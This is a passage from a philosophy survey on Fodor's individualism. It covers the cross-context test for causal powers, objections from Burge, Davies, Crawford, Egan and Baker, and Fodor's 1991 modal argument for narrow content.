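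Fodor needs the test to give the result "different" for the rocks, and it never does. Baker's conclusion therefore still holds in the case she left out. Fodor does better with the twins, as long as he can count only glasses of liquid as effects and include only hearers who know nothing about the speaker's past.

### Hearts, senses and normal environments

Critics also object to treating all contexts as equally relevant. Burge imagines two intrinsically indistinguishable organs. One is a heart, which pumps blood, and the other pumps digestive waste. They seem to belong to different biological kinds. But if a surgeon switched them, each would do the other's work, so under the test they have the same causal powers.

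In a passage Crawford quotes, Burge says that Fodor ignores how "specific relations between an entity and its normal environment" can matter to a special science, which is any science other than basic physics, such as biology, geology or psychology. An electron has no normal environment, so a physicist has no reason to prefer one context to another, but a biologist does. Burge accuses Fodor of treating the special sciences like physics.

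The philosopher Martin Davies made the same point independently. In his example, which Crawford mentions, two information-processing systems contain intrinsically similar components, the "visex" and the "audex", and someone switches them. The names suggest vision and hearing, and a theory of perception would presumably say that one component carries information about what is seen and the other about what is heard, although either could do the other's job. The example belongs to a debate about David Marr's computational theory of vision. Egan's *Individualism, Computation and Perceptual Content* places Davies with Burge among those who think that Marr's theory sorts perceptual states partly by the perceiver's environment.

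The two organs are a problem for Fodor's main argument whether or not they differ in causal powers. If they do, then causal powers don't depend only on a thing's own microstructure. If they don't, then biologists put things with the same causal powers into different kinds, which Fodor's premise about scientific classification doesn't allow. He could deny that being a heart is a taxonomic property in biology, but it would be strange for a philosopher to tell biologists this. Or he could give up the general claims and argue that psychology is a special case.

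Robert Van Gulick (1989) raised a related objection, which Mahdavi and Zakeri report along with Fodor's answer. In his example, two structurally identical organisms live in different environments, and one can hide much better than the other. He argued that we have good reason to classify the organisms differently if these are their stable, natural environments and not places where they happen to have ended up.

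In 1991 Fodor reworked the case. He and his twin are both green, but everything else in Fodor's world is red, while everything in his twin's world is green. The twin can hide because he matches his surroundings, and Fodor can't. Yet the same conditionals are true of both, since either would stand out in the red world and disappear in the green one. The test therefore seems to miss a power that the twin has and Fodor lacks.

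Fodor answered that "the colour of his environment" is ambiguous. It may mean green, in which case Fodor matches it too, and the two share a power that is more useful where the twin lives. Or it may mean whatever colour surrounds the twin. If the twin still matched his surroundings in the red world, he would be red. He could then hide there and the green Fodor could not, so the test does detect a difference in causal powers.

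The first half of this answer is convincing, but the second half raises a problem, because a twin who is red in the red world is no longer Fodor's duplicate there. Fodor has moved the relational property from one context to another and let the man's intrinsic properties change to fit. We could treat planets in the same way. In any context, a planet goes round a star, so planets would have a power that other rocks lack. But in any context, a thought about water is also apt to cause requests for water. This version of the test would give Fodor the result he wants about planets, but broad content would pass it too.

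Mahdavi and Zakeri think that Van Gulick begs the question, since Fodor meant the test to rule out counting a difference between two things in their home environments as a difference in their causal powers. That is fair, but Fodor's critics can say the same of him, because the test treats a thing's home environment as just one context among many, which they deny. Crawford suspects that Fodor and Burge are begging the question against each other.

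The philosopher Frederick Adams, whom Mahdavi and Zakeri also discuss, gives another argument for the home environment. Oscar's thoughts about water normally lead him to drink, and his thoughts about poisoned water don't. If a demon made poisoned water look like ordinary water to him, the two kinds of thought would have equal power. Adams says this wouldn't show that the content of Oscar's thoughts is irrelevant to explaining what he did before the demon appeared, and that the equal power of the twins' thoughts on one planet doesn't show that content is irrelevant either. He is right about the demon, but the comparison doesn't help him much. Fodor claimed that the twins' thoughts have the same effects in *every* shared context. Thoughts about water and thoughts about poisoned water have different effects in at least one shared context, ordinary life on Earth, so the test already counts their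 powers as different.

Some sciences, it seems, may give special weight to normal environments. If a heart stops, the animal's tissues run short of oxygen, and if an organ that pumps waste stops, something else goes wrong. These generalisations are useful because animals have their organs in the usual places. A heart in a laboratory jar circulates no blood, but that doesn't refute them. *Individualism and the Cross Contexts Test* (1997) reports two criticisms of Fodor's test. Critics have said that it doesn't allow for the exceptions that special-science laws can tolerate, and that it counts explanatory relational properties as causally irrelevant. The article refines the test to meet both complaints while keeping its role in Fodor's argument.

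An obvious way to refine the cross-context test would be to consider only contexts in which the science's laws are supposed to hold. Biologists could then ignore a heart sewn into a gut. But Fodor would have to explain why psychologists may not also ignore Oscar's trip to Twin Earth. If the trip is abnormal, it no longer matters that Oscar would get XYZ there, and Fodor loses his reply to the original objection.

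Allowing psychology to favour normal environments makes it possible for twins to belong to different psychological kinds, but a critic of Fodor still has to show that classifying them separately is useful. Biologists distinguish the heart from the waste pump because they have different things to say about the two organs, such as what happens when each fails. But everything psychologists say about people who think about H2O may be equally true of people who think about XYZ. It also isn't always clear what someone's normal environment is. If Oscar moves to Twin Earth and stays for thirty years, Earth and Twin Earth could both count as normal for him.

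### Crawford's sensitivity criterion

Crawford accepts what Burge and Davies say about the special sciences but still wants psychology to classify twins together. He thinks the critics read the cross-context test too literally, partly because Fodor encouraged them to. Fodor remarked, for example, that brains in vats are "just special cases of Twins". Taken strictly, this means that the only powers of Oscar's brain that matter to psychology are those it would share with a duplicate in a tank. But a brain in a tank does nothing that a psychologist would want to explain. Putting the rest of the body in the tank wouldn't help, since the person would just move like a marionette. Crawford doubts that Fodor, who had long defended the independence of the special sciences, wanted a psychology of this kind.

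Crawford returns to astronomy to illustrate what he takes to be the real point. The planet Terra orbits a star called Sol. If Terra had orbited a duplicate star, Twin Sol, it would still have moved in an ellipse. With no star at all, it would not have. So being a planet affects Terra's causal powers, but being a planet of Sol in particular does not.

An opponent might object that the effects in the first comparison do differ, since Terra orbits Sol in one case and Twin Sol in the other. Crawford replies that this confuses a law with one of its applications. To explain why Terra orbits Sol, an astronomer has to mention Sol, but only to state the circumstances the law is applied to. The law itself concerns things like mass and distance. If being Sol belonged in the law, a planet would behave differently around another star of exactly the same mass and at the same distance, which is absurd.

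Crawford states the general distinction in logical notation. Let R be some relation, such as orbiting, let F be a property, such as having a certain mass, and let *a* be a particular thing or stuff. He contrasts two relational properties that x might have:

- ∃y(Rxy & Fy): x stands in R to something that has F.
- ∃y(Rxy & y = *a*): x stands in R to *a* itself.

Having a property of the first form rather than lacking it can affect a thing's causal powers, but having one of the second form rather than a similar property that involves *b* instead of *a* does not. In psychology, Crawford takes F to be something that people can discriminate, such as the look and taste of a liquid. A thirsty man who sees a clear, odourless liquid in a glass will drink it. He will also drink it if somebody has secretly replaced the H2O with XYZ, but he won't drink if the glass is empty. So the causal powers of his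 thoughts depend on whether something that looks like water is present, but not on whether it is H2O or XYZ.

This gives Fodor both of the results that Baker said he couldn't have, but it makes a different comparison. On Baker's readings, we replace one rock with another and ask whether the same surroundings would bring the same effects. Crawford keeps the rock and changes its surroundings. Scientists often do this, and it is a sensible way to find out which features of the surroundings matter. But it drops the requirement that two things be in the same context before we can compare them, so little of the original test remains.

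The criterion also needs some adjustment. Crawford says that psychological laws won't mention properties beyond the "threshold of discrimination" of the creatures they apply to. But a tasteless sedative in someone's drink can change how he thinks and acts even if he can't discriminate it. The criterion should presumably be whether a difference affects the person at all, through perception or otherwise. This adjustment doesn't change Crawford's verdict on the twins, because by stipulation XYZ has the same effects on the body as H2O.

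Chemical kinds are harder to dismiss than individual stars, because chemists have laws about H2O, while no science has a law that mentions Sol. Crawford answers that H2O is a chemical kind and not a psychological one. That may be so, but someone who thinks psychologists should explain why Oscar asks for *water* won't accept it without an argument.

Crawford also varies a different relation from the one that separates the twins. He changes the liquid in the glass, but the twins differ in the liquid they grew up with. To test that relation, we would have to keep the same liquid in the glass and change Oscar's past without changing anything inside him. Oscar would still drink from the same glass, but on Putnam's and Burge's view he would be asking for twin water.

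Fodor had recognised this problem by 1991. In a passage that Baker quotes, he conceded that "whatever the context of utterance, my utterance is a water request", while his twin's is always a request for twin water. The twins' actions differ when we describe them by what they are about, and moving the twins doesn't remove the difference. Fodor called this difference "the challenge to individualism and local supervenience". His reply about the chair can't meet it, because moving the chair leaves the nails in the floor, whereas Oscar would be asking for water on any planet. Fodor still denied that the twins' thoughts differ in their causal powers. He now argued that the link between thinking about water and asking for water is a conceptual truth, and that a difference in effects that follows from a conceptual truth is no evidence of a difference in causal power.

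## Whether twins behave differently

Fodor considered this difference as an objection in *Psychosemantics*, before he conceded it. The objection is that asking for water and asking for twin water are different actions, so the two men's thoughts have different effects whatever liquid they receive. If different effects mean different causal powers, then by Fodor's own account of science, psychology should classify the thoughts as different kinds.

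The objector grants that the twins' lips and tongues move in the same way. Their behaviour differs only when we describe it by its content, that is, by what each man is asking for. Egan notes in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* that the objector can't defend this description by saying that the men have different intentions, because whether their intentions are of different kinds is what the argument is meant to settle. The objector must first show, without appealing to intentions, that we sort at least some behaviour by its surroundings, and only then draw a conclusion about the thoughts behind it.

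Some behaviour seems to meet this condition. A tourist who reads a line aloud from a menu he can't understand may have ordered tripe, whatever he had in mind. The public meaning of the words determines what he ordered, and the public meaning of "water" on Earth could likewise determine what Oscar asked for.

### Fodor's reply about brain states

Fodor first replies that this reasoning would prove too much. Oscar and his twin are each in a brain state that leads them to say "Bring water". If their utterances count as different behaviour, Fodor writes, "it looks as though our brain states differ in their behavioral consequences". The brain states would then differ in their causal powers, and so in kind. But the twins' brains are exactly alike, and nobody thinks a neurologist should classify them differently because their lakes contain different substances.

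Egan finds the intended force of this reply unclear. She reconstructs it as an argument that reduces the objector's starting point to absurdity:

1. Suppose that the twins' behaviour is of different types.
2. Behaviour is a causal consequence of brain states.
3. So the twins' brain states have different causal powers (from 1 and 2).
4. Scientific theories sort states by their causal powers.
5. So the twins' brain states are of different types (from 3 and 4, since neurology is a science).
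6. But it is absurd to think that their brain states are of different types simply because they live in worlds with different liquids.
7. So we should not count the twins' behaviour as being of different types.

She thinks the argument goes wrong at step 3, and explains why with a story about answering machines. A company makes a machine for the singles market that greets callers in a synthesised voice with "I love you. Please leave a message." The Isle of View Hotel then orders one that says "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The technicians point out that the two greetings have the same acoustic form, so the company can send the hotel the model it already makes.

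The two messages are of different types, even though the machines are physically identical. A linguist would give them different grammatical structures and meanings, since one greeting is a declaration of love and the other is the name of a hotel. A physicist would still put the machines in the same kind. The linguist and the physicist don't contradict each other, because the messages differ because of where the machines are, not because of what they can do. Reasoning like Fodor's would lead to the plainly wrong conclusion that the messages are of the same type. On that reasoning, if the messages were of different types, the physical states that cause them would need different causal powers and so would also be of different types, which is absurd for physically identical machines. Calling the recorded sounds ambiguous makes no difference, since linguists would still distinguish the two readings,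 and we could tell only from the context which one a caller should take.

The argument about the machines works only if linguistic types supervene on the machines' physical states, so that messages can't differ in linguistic type unless the machines differ physically. This assumption is false. Step 3 of the argument about the twins needs a similar assumption, that behaviour can't differ in type unless brain states do. Anyone who describes requests partly by the speaker's surroundings rejects this, so Fodor can't assume it without begging the question.

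Step 2 doesn't supply what is missing, because it concerns particular events (tokens), while the conclusion concerns the kinds they belong to (types). Oscar's saying "Bring water" at noon on Tuesday is a token, and some event in his brain caused it. It doesn't follow that every way of sorting utterances matches a way of sorting brain events. Rowlands (1988), in *Anomalism, Supervenience, and Explanation in Cognitive Psychology*, draws a similar distinction between particular events, which cause other particular events, and properties, which have causal power if events enter into causal relations because they have those properties. A brain event can cause an utterance that is a request for water even though nothing about the brain event makes the utterance a request for *water* rather than twin water.

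This defeats the seven-step argument, but Fodor may have meant something more modest. He says that if the objection shows that the twins' mental states differ, it is hard to see why it doesn't show that their brain states differ too. He can say this without accepting step 3. He may only be pointing out that an opponent who infers different thoughts from different requests has given no reason not to infer different brain states as well. On this reading, the reply is good, and the answering machines support it by showing that this kind of inference is unreliable.

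### What the objector has to add

Egan turns the same point against the objector. Inferring different thoughts from different requests assumes that behaviour can't differ in type unless mental states do. The objector is no more entitled to this assumption than Fodor is to the one about brains. The tourist shows how it can fail. He and a local man who loves tripe may both have ordered tripe, though only the local man wanted it, and a second tourist with the same vague hope of lunch may have ordered soup from the next line of the menu. When public meaning determines what someone has asked for, the request is a poor guide to the thought behind it.

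Fodor exploits this weakness in his other 1987 reply, where he draws a comparison with someone who believes in H-particles and says that these must differ from T-particles because they cause "H-particle interactions". Egan traces the mistake to another assumption of the same form, that interactions can't differ in type unless the particles do. This reply also fits badly with the seven-step version of Fodor's reply about brains. There he would be inferring a difference in causes from a difference in effects, but here he denies that one may do so. This is another reason to prefer the modest reading.

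Fodor also has a simple alternative to the objector's explanation of the requests. On his account, the twins are in the same psychological state, which results in a request for water where people use "water" for H2O and in a request for twin water where they use it for XYZ. Similarly, a single design explains both machines' greetings once we know who bought each machine.

An example from Baker makes the difference between the twins' behaviour look more substantial. Her two duplicates live in communities that use the word "jade" differently, and each appears on a quiz show. The host holds up a piece of nephrite and asks what it is. Both women answer, "The stone is jade." The answer wins the grand prize in the community where "jade" covers both nephrite and jadeite, but loses in the one where it covers only jadeite. The winner can retire, while the loser goes back to a dreary job.

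Baker says the truth conditions of the women's beliefs help explain these results, because the winning answer would have lost if the belief behind it had had the other truth condition. That seems right, but the answer would also have lost if the winner had belonged to the other community, and the truth condition would have differed because the community did. Fodor can say that both women were in the same state but faced judges who followed different dictionaries. The example shows that describing beliefs by their content can pick out differences with large consequences, but whether psychology should count them as differences between the contestants is still open.

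### Bodily movement and intentional action

The dispute so far has depended on how behaviour is described. Pei borrows Stich's distinction between narrow and broad descriptions. A narrow description mentions only the body's movements, in physical or geometrical terms, such as an arm moving at so many metres per second. A broad description also includes the person's environment or history. Opening a fridge is broad behaviour, because the same movements in an empty room would not open one. Selling a car is also broad behaviour, as the case of Stich's replica showed.

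The two ways of describing behaviour can group the same cases differently. Oscar and his twin make the same movements but ask for different things. Two people can also perform the same kind of action with different movements, as when one sells a car by signing a form and the other by nodding at an auction.

Narrow descriptions of behaviour are attractive because a person's internal states seem to be enough to explain behaviour described that way. In Pei's example, someone sees his friend Lorraine, recognises her, waves and says "Hi, Lorraine." If a hologram had stimulated his visual cortex in the same way, he would still have waved and spoken. We don't need to know whether Lorraine was really there to explain his movements. Stich admitted that people describe behaviour broadly in everyday talk, but he denied that a science has to do the same. As Pei quotes him, "the psychologist must select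 or formulate an appropriate descriptive language for his explananda", the things the psychologist wants to explain.

Pei replies that actual psychology doesn't keep to this restriction. He cites Barbara Von Eckardt, who holds that cognitive psychology mainly explains capacities, such as understanding language or solving logic problems, and that these are mostly not behaviour. This counts against Stich's claim that psychology should explain only bodily movements. It counts less against individualism, since the twins may well share these capacities.

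Narrow descriptions also have a problem unrelated to twins. Someone who wants a drink may speak, write a note, point at a jug or walk to the tap. These have little in common as movements, but we group them because they serve the same purpose. A psychology that described only movements would miss this pattern. This is a problem for Fodor because he wants to save explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, which mostly explain what people do on purpose.

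Descriptions by broad content can miss patterns as well. Egan reports Loar's example of Paul, an English speaker who believes that he has arthritis in his ankles. On a visit to Paris he hears of a disease called "arthrite". He doesn't realise that this is the French word for arthritis, and concludes that he has two diseases. The belief he formed in English and the one he formed in French seem to have the same broad content, that he has arthritis in his ankles. But he also believes, in English, that he should take aspirin if he has arthritis in his ankles, and only the first belief combines with this one to make him take it. To predict what Paul will do, we need to know how he thinks of the disease as well as which disease it is.

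Behavior can also be described in terms that go beyond bodily movement but apply to both twins. Crawford suggests a rough law that a thirsty person who believes that some liquid is called "water" will drink it. This law concerns drinking, not the movement of an arm, and it covers both twins. It also covers people who are not physical duplicates, which is why we can play practical jokes on strangers by switching their glasses.

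So an individualist can reject descriptions in terms of bare movement and still say that the twins do the same thing, because both ask for the liquid they call "water". But Crawford's law about things called "water" leaves out a Frenchman who asks for "eau", even though he does what Oscar does in one ordinary sense. A description by broad content groups him with Oscar, because both ask for water. Crawford could rewrite the law to mention the look of the liquid instead of its name, and it would then cover all three men. It is much harder to say whether every useful generalisation about what people ask for, buy and avoid could be rewritten this way.

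### Choosing between the descriptions

Pei reconstructs an argument, suggested by Fodor's remarks on mechanisms, that psychology should describe behaviour narrowly. If psychology described behaviour broadly, twins would sometimes behave differently, so their thoughts would have to have different causal powers. Fodor thinks that would require a crazy causal mechanism.

Pei accepts that different behaviour implies different causal powers, but objects that surroundings may help determine a thought's powers without causing any change in the thinker. Egan's answering machines suggest a reason to reject the argument earlier, at the step Pei accepts, because they behave differently without differing in causal powers. If either objection is right, the argument gives someone who favours broad descriptions no reason to give them up.

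The other side can't settle the matter by appealing to everyday speech, since Stich is right that a science may choose its own terms. Rowlands defends relational descriptions differently, arguing that a property can help explain something without having causal power. Sally may want a thing because it belongs to Fred, and Sam may like a pizza because it has no anchovies, but Rowlands doesn't think that belonging to Fred or lacking anchovies has causal power. If broad content works like this, it could explain the twins' requests without giving their thoughts different causal powers. Fodor's critics would then not need the objection from behaviour, and would instead be disputing his premise that science sorts things by their causal powers. The Sally example is doubtful, though, because she would want the thing just as much if she wrongly believed it was Fred's, so her belief seems to be what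 explains her desire.

Wilson (1993), in *Against A Priori Arguments for Individualism*, distinguishes arguments that rely on general claims about science or causation from arguments that rely on how psychologists explain things. He thinks the general arguments fail, and that we should look at scientific practice to see whether relational properties belong in a science. Baker makes a similar point about behaviour. Parents might take a child to a psychologist because he keeps giving wrong answers when they suspect he knows the right ones. The psychologist would have to explain why the answers were wrong, and describing how the child's mouth moved would not help much.

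Egan thinks the choice depends on what a theory is for. Psychologists looking for the mechanism behind an ability, such as seeing shapes, will probably describe twins alike, because the mechanism would be the same in another environment. Social psychologists take people's abilities for granted and study how they behave in a particular setting, so their descriptions will probably depend on that setting. But even these descriptions need not distinguish Oscar from his twin. A social psychologist studying how towns react to a scare about their drinking supply would look at rumours, officials and the price of bottled drinks, and might find the same things on Twin Earth.

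## The 1991 modal argument and its critics

Fodor developed this reply in "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content" (1991). Baker sets out the reasoning that the paper supports in four steps:

1. All scientific taxonomies sort states by their causal powers.
2. Intentional psychology sorts states by their intentional content.
3. A difference in broad content is not enough for a relevant difference in causal powers.
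4. Therefore, intentional psychology sorts states by their narrow content.

Nearly everything new in the paper is a defence of step 3.

### Fodor's condition on causal powers

Fodor begins with a schema for comparing two causes, C1 and C2, and their effects, E1 and E2:

- C1 has the property CP1 where C2 has CP2.
- E1 has the property EP1 where E2 has EP2.
- The difference between the causes is responsible for the difference between the effects. If C1 had had CP2 instead of CP1, E1 would have had EP2 instead of EP1. If C2 had had CP1 instead of CP2, E2 would have had EP1 instead of EP2.

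The twins fit this schema. Oscar's thought is about water and his twin's is about twin water, and their requests differ in the same way. If Oscar's thought had been about twin water, he would have asked for twin water. Duplicate chunks of rock also fit the schema if one is a planet and the other drifts through empty space. The planet has a Keplerian (elliptical) orbit and the other rock does not.

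Fodor wants to count being a planet as a causal power, but not thinking about water as opposed to twin water, so he needs a condition that only being a planet meets. He proposes that the difference between CP1 and CP2 is a difference in causal power only if its link with the difference between EP1 and EP2 is not a conceptual truth.

Two men own boots of the same make and size, and one of the men is a burglar. Each boot leaves a print in the mud, and the prints differ in that only one is a burglar's bootprint. This fits the schema, because if the honest man had been a burglar, his boot would have left a burglar's bootprint. But nobody thinks that a boot gains any power to affect mud when its owner takes up burglary. The prints differ because we classified them by the boots that made them, and the boots differ.

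Fodor thinks the twins' behaviour is like this. When a thought about water leads someone to drill a well, he is drilling for water, and when a thought about twin water leads his twin to drill, the twin is drilling for twin water. This link is a conceptual truth, which anyone who understands the descriptions can see without knowing anything about wells or brains. So, on his view, the fact that the two men are drilling for different things does not make the difference between their thoughts a difference in causal power.

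The link is conceptual only if we describe the drilling, or the request, by the thought behind it. The tourist who ordered tripe from a menu he couldn't understand was not thinking about tripe. If the public meaning of a speaker's words determines what he asks for, someone thinking about water may ask for something else, and the link between thought and request is contingent. But Fodor would hardly need his condition in that case, because he could attribute the difference between the requests to the community's use of the words rather than to the speakers' thoughts.

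Being a planet meets the condition because its link with an elliptical orbit is contingent. Astronomers before Kepler explained the planets' motions with circles, and their mistake was about the heavens rather than the meaning of "planet". The case of going round a star is less clear. If going round a star is part of what we mean by "planet", then being a planet is not a causal power in virtue of its responsibility for going round a star. Before Copernicus, however, people used the word for lights that they thought circled the Earth. This seems to be one of the difficulties that Baker, in a note, says the notion of conceptual truth raises.

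Fodor can accept a mixed verdict on planets, since he holds that a property might fail to be a causal power in virtue of one effect and still be one in virtue of another. He has therefore shown only that the difference between thinking about water and thinking about twin water is not a difference in causal power in virtue of what the twins' behaviour is directed at. It might still be one in virtue of something else.

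The argument is modal because it depends on the distinction between what must be true and what merely is true. A conceptual truth holds in every possible world. A causal connection, on the usual view, holds only in some, because the laws of nature could have been different. To apply Fodor's condition, we therefore look for a possible world in which the cause has its property but the effect lacks the corresponding property. There are worlds where planets move in squares, so the connection between being a planet and having a particular orbit is not conceptual. If we describe drilling by the thought that causes it, there is no world where a thought about water leads someone to drill for twin water, so that connection is conceptual.

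Philosophers had already used conceptual connections to argue for something more radical. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, describes how the connection between a person's reasons and her actions has been used to argue that reasons don't cause actions at all, and that explaining actions is fundamentally different from explaining nature. The first claim follows from this connection and Hume's principle that causes and effects have no conceptual connection. The usual reply is that events can be conceptually connected under one description and not under another. It is a conceptual truth that the cause of the fire caused the fire, but if the cause was a dropped match, the match still started the fire.

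Fodor's claim is much more limited. He thinks Oscar's thought causes his request, and denies only that one particular difference between that thought and his twin's is a difference in causal power. The condition is only necessary, so a difference that meets it may still not be a difference in causal power. The condition also does not explain what narrow content is or establish that the twins' thoughts have any.

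### Bush's favourite drink

Stich found a way around the condition. Suppose that water is George Bush's favourite drink. Then Oscar's thoughts about water are thoughts about Bush's favourite drink, and they lead him to ask for water, while his twin's thoughts about twin water lead him to ask for twin water. But it is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about Bush's favourite drink lead to requests for water, since Bush might have preferred beer. Merely redescribing Oscar's thought has therefore given us a contingent link. If that were enough to meet the condition, hardly anything would fail it.

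Fodor replied by adding that a further conditional must not be a conceptual truth either. As Baker reports it, the conditional is that if B is a property that water behaviours have, then if my thoughts are water thoughts, my behaviours have B. Water behaviours include asking for water and drilling for it.

Let B be the property of being concerned with Bush's favourite drink. In a world where Bush prefers beer, water behaviours don't have this property, so the first clause of the conditional is false and there is no counterexample. In a world where water behaviours do have it, people whose thoughts about water lead them to act are producing water behaviour, so their behaviour is concerned with Bush's favourite drink. The conditional therefore holds in every world. Fodor can conclude that Bush's tastes don't help to turn the difference between the twins into a difference in causal power.

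He also had to show that some conditionals of this form are contingent, because otherwise nothing would be a causal power. In his example, thinking about topology gives people headaches. The following conditional is then true: if being painful is a property of headaches, then if someone is thinking about topology, that person's mental state is painful. But it is contingent, because in some other possible world headaches are painful and people think about topology without getting them. So the amended condition allows topology thoughts to have the power to cause pain.

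As Baker presents them, the objection and the amendment are slightly mismatched. In Stich's case the phrase "Bush's favourite drink" describes the thought, but in Fodor's conditional it describes the behaviour. Fodor could fix this by adding another conditional: if only water thoughts have some property, then thoughts with that property lead to water behaviours. That conditional is a conceptual truth if the link between water thoughts and water behaviours is one, so a property like being about Bush's favourite drink would also fail.

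Fodor never wrote out the amended condition in full, and Baker reconstructs it. On her version, CP1 and CP2 are different causal powers only if neither of these is a conceptual truth:

- **Clause (i):** causes that differ in that one has CP1 and the other has CP2 have effects that differ in that one has EP1 and the other has EP2.
- **Clause (ii):** if B is a property that events with EP1 have, then if C1 has CP1, E1 has B.

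She says she can only guess how clause (ii) should be worded and that it needs further work. But she doesn't see how any better wording could block her counterexample.

### The jade quiz show

In the counterexample, two duplicates on a quiz show, whom Baker calls A and B, each identify a piece of nephrite as "jade". A wins and B loses, because only A's community counts nephrite as jade. Experts and informed buyers in both communities know that nephrite and jadeite are different stones and that jadeite is much more valuable. A and B don't know this, and neither buys jewellery.

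In Fodor's schema, the causes are two brain states of the same neurophysiological type, and the effects are two acoustically identical utterances. CP1 is the property of being a belief that is true if and only if the stone is jadeite or nephrite. CP2 is the property of being a belief that is true if and only if the stone is jadeite. EP1 is being a winning answer and EP2 is being a losing one. According to Baker, A's answer would have lost if her belief had had the same truth condition as B's.

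Baker argues that neither clause of the condition excludes this difference. The connection between having a belief with A's truth condition and giving a winning answer is contingent, like the connection between topology and headaches. If someone had shown A the same stone and asked her the same question somewhere other than a quiz show, she would have said the same thing and won nothing. Winning also has further effects. The audience cheers A and groans at B, so the women stop being duplicates. When A's husband asks where her money came from, she can cite her winning answer as the cause.

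Fodor states the condition for causes and effects in general, so Baker only has to show that a difference in broad content can meet it. The claim that psychology has no use for the category of winning answers would not defend the condition, even if it were true.

One worry is that the judges may make the difference, not the beliefs. In the original story, A's belief and her judges come from the same community, so we need to separate them. Suppose A travels to B's community and enters the show there without saying where she is from. Baker assumes that A's belief keeps its truth condition, so it is still true, but the judges take "jade" in their own sense and mark her wrong. If B enters the show in A's community, she wins with a false belief. Winning the prize therefore seems to depend on where the show is held.

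The case fits the schema because Fodor defines responsibility by what would have happened if the causes had had different properties, and this definition doesn't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it. If A's belief had had B's truth condition, she would presumably have grown up in B's community and faced B's judges, and she would have lost for that reason. Similarly, if the barometer had been falling this morning, there would have been a storm this afternoon, but barometers don't cause storms. Fodor could tighten the definition, and Baker's first version of the case would then no longer fit.

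Baker sets another version at an international Quiz Show Olympics, where translators determine what each contestant has said. A and B now face the same judges, but A still wins and B still loses. Someone might object that the women should differ only in the truth conditions of their mental states, and not in any other way the judges can detect. Baker, who says the philosopher Paul Boghossian put a similar point to her, calls this restriction ad hoc. International competitions draw attention to contestants' nationalities, and she thinks the two beliefs could differ in truth condition only if the communities also differed in other ways, and that she is free to use those differences in her example.

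She is right that Fodor can't insist on a difference in truth conditions alone, since nobody expects being a planet to have effects without a star. But the translators, like Smith on Burge's spaceship, act on their information about each speaker, so B would receive the prize if an official mixed up the two women's passports.

Baker would reply that a detector can be reliable without being infallible, and that Fodor allows that a detector is possible for any contingent property. This is true, but it gives the content of A's belief the same standing as a coin's having been in Napoleon's pocket. That may be enough for Baker, who claims only that Fodor's condition does not exclude broad content, but it would not show that psychology must use broad content in its laws.

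Baker also distinguishes two meanings of "the winning answer". It might mean the answer that the judges accept as correct, in which case winning depends on judges or detectors. Or it might mean the answer that is correct, whether or not anyone recognises it. On that reading, A's answer is the winning one even in B's studio, though she leaves without any money.

If winning means being correct, the case begins to look like Stich's. It seems to be a conceptual truth that if a stone is nephrite, someone who says it is jadeite or nephrite is correct. The only remaining contingent facts are that the stone was nephrite and that the question came up in a quiz. These facts provide a new description of an answer whose content is already settled, just as Bush's tastes provide a new description of Oscar's request for water.

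Fodor's best answer to Baker is that his amendment already covers her example. His conditional about Bush concerned water behaviours, which go with water thoughts by definition. The corresponding class in Baker's example is answers to the effect that the stone is jadeite or nephrite, but her clause (ii) uses winning answers instead. With the right class, the conditional is that if winning is a property of such answers, then A's answer wins if her belief has that truth condition. This is as much a conceptual truth as the conditional about Bush. Contrary to what Baker expected, a better wording does block the counterexample.

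### Two readings of the amendment

The same wording causes a problem for Fodor's planet example. Planetary motions are by definition the motions of planets, so it is also true in every possible world that if being elliptical is a property of planetary motions, then if this rock is a planet, its motion is elliptical. This holds even in a world where planets move in squares, because the first clause is false there. If the amendment excludes A's winning answer for this kind of reason, it also excludes the planet's elliptical motion, which Fodor used as an example of an effect that passes.

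Fodor could object that we should start from elliptical motions rather than planetary motions, because moving in an ellipse is the effect we are interested in. The conditional is then that if B is a property of elliptical motions, then if this rock is a planet, its motion has B. This is contingent, as Fodor wants. But Stich can then start from the effect that interests him, behaviour concerned with Bush's favourite drink. It is also contingent that thoughts about water lead to behaviour with the properties that such behaviour has, so Stich's case passes the test again.

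We can call the reading direct if we start from the effect in question, and indirect if we start from a class of effects that is linked to the cause by definition. The table gives the results for the examples so far.

| Effect | Direct reading | Indirect reading | What Fodor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscar's request is for water | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Oscar's request is for Bush's favourite drink | Passes | Excluded | Excluded |
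| A's answer wins | Passes | Excluded | Excluded |
| The planet moves in an ellipse | Passes | Excluded | Passes |
| Thinking about topology hurts | Passes | Excluded | Passes |

The indirect reading excludes every property, because for any property we can define a class of the effects of things that have it. Fodor could restrict the reading to classes that people already recognise, such as water behaviours, but astronomers have long recognised planetary motions as a class, so the restricted reading would still exclude the property of being a planet.

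Christensen (1992), in *Causal powers and conceptual connections*, argues that Fodor's argument relies on inconsistent interpretations of its condition, and that no consistent interpretation yields the results Fodor claims. This is correct for these two readings. Fodor's wording does not make it easy to find others. In some places he says that the schema relates events, and in others that it relates types of event. Baker notes that he uses "causal power" sometimes for a property and sometimes for the thing that has it.

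Fodor may still have a way out. Bush's tastes only let us describe Oscar's request in another way, without affecting the request itself, and the rules of the quiz do the same for the sounds that A makes. Gravity, by contrast, bends the planet's path, and topology in Fodor's example causes the pain. So he could exclude a difference between causes whenever its link with the effect follows from a conceptual truth together with facts that only describe the effect further. This gives the result he needs in every row of the table.

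But the repair makes the argument less interesting. To apply it, we must already know which facts act on an effect and which merely describe it. This is easy to tell with planets, but people disagree about behaviour. Burge's supporters may say that a community's use of "water" helps to make an utterance the kind of act it is, and that the kind of act is what psychologists want to explain. Fodor can call this a mere description, but he can no longer defend that claim with the distinction between conceptual and contingent truths, which was supposed to settle the matter.

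Wilson treats the 1991 paper as one of several attempts to loosen the phrase "by causal powers" so that sciences that sort things by their relations still count as sorting them by causal powers. He admits he has no argument that this can't work. But he thinks it is no coincidence that the proposals he knows of either make sense of the relational categories that sciences use but fail to support individualism, or support individualism but can't explain why those categories are acceptable. The direct reading has the first fault, since it lets in both planets and A's winning answer, and the indirect reading has the second.

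Crawford leaves the condition aside in a note, saying that Christopher Peacocke had answered Fodor well in 1993 on whether explanations that appeal to relational mental properties violate it. Frederick Adams also discussed the argument in 1993 in *Philosophical Psychology*, and the same issue includes a short exchange between him and Lilly-Marlene Russow.

### Wanting water and wanting beer

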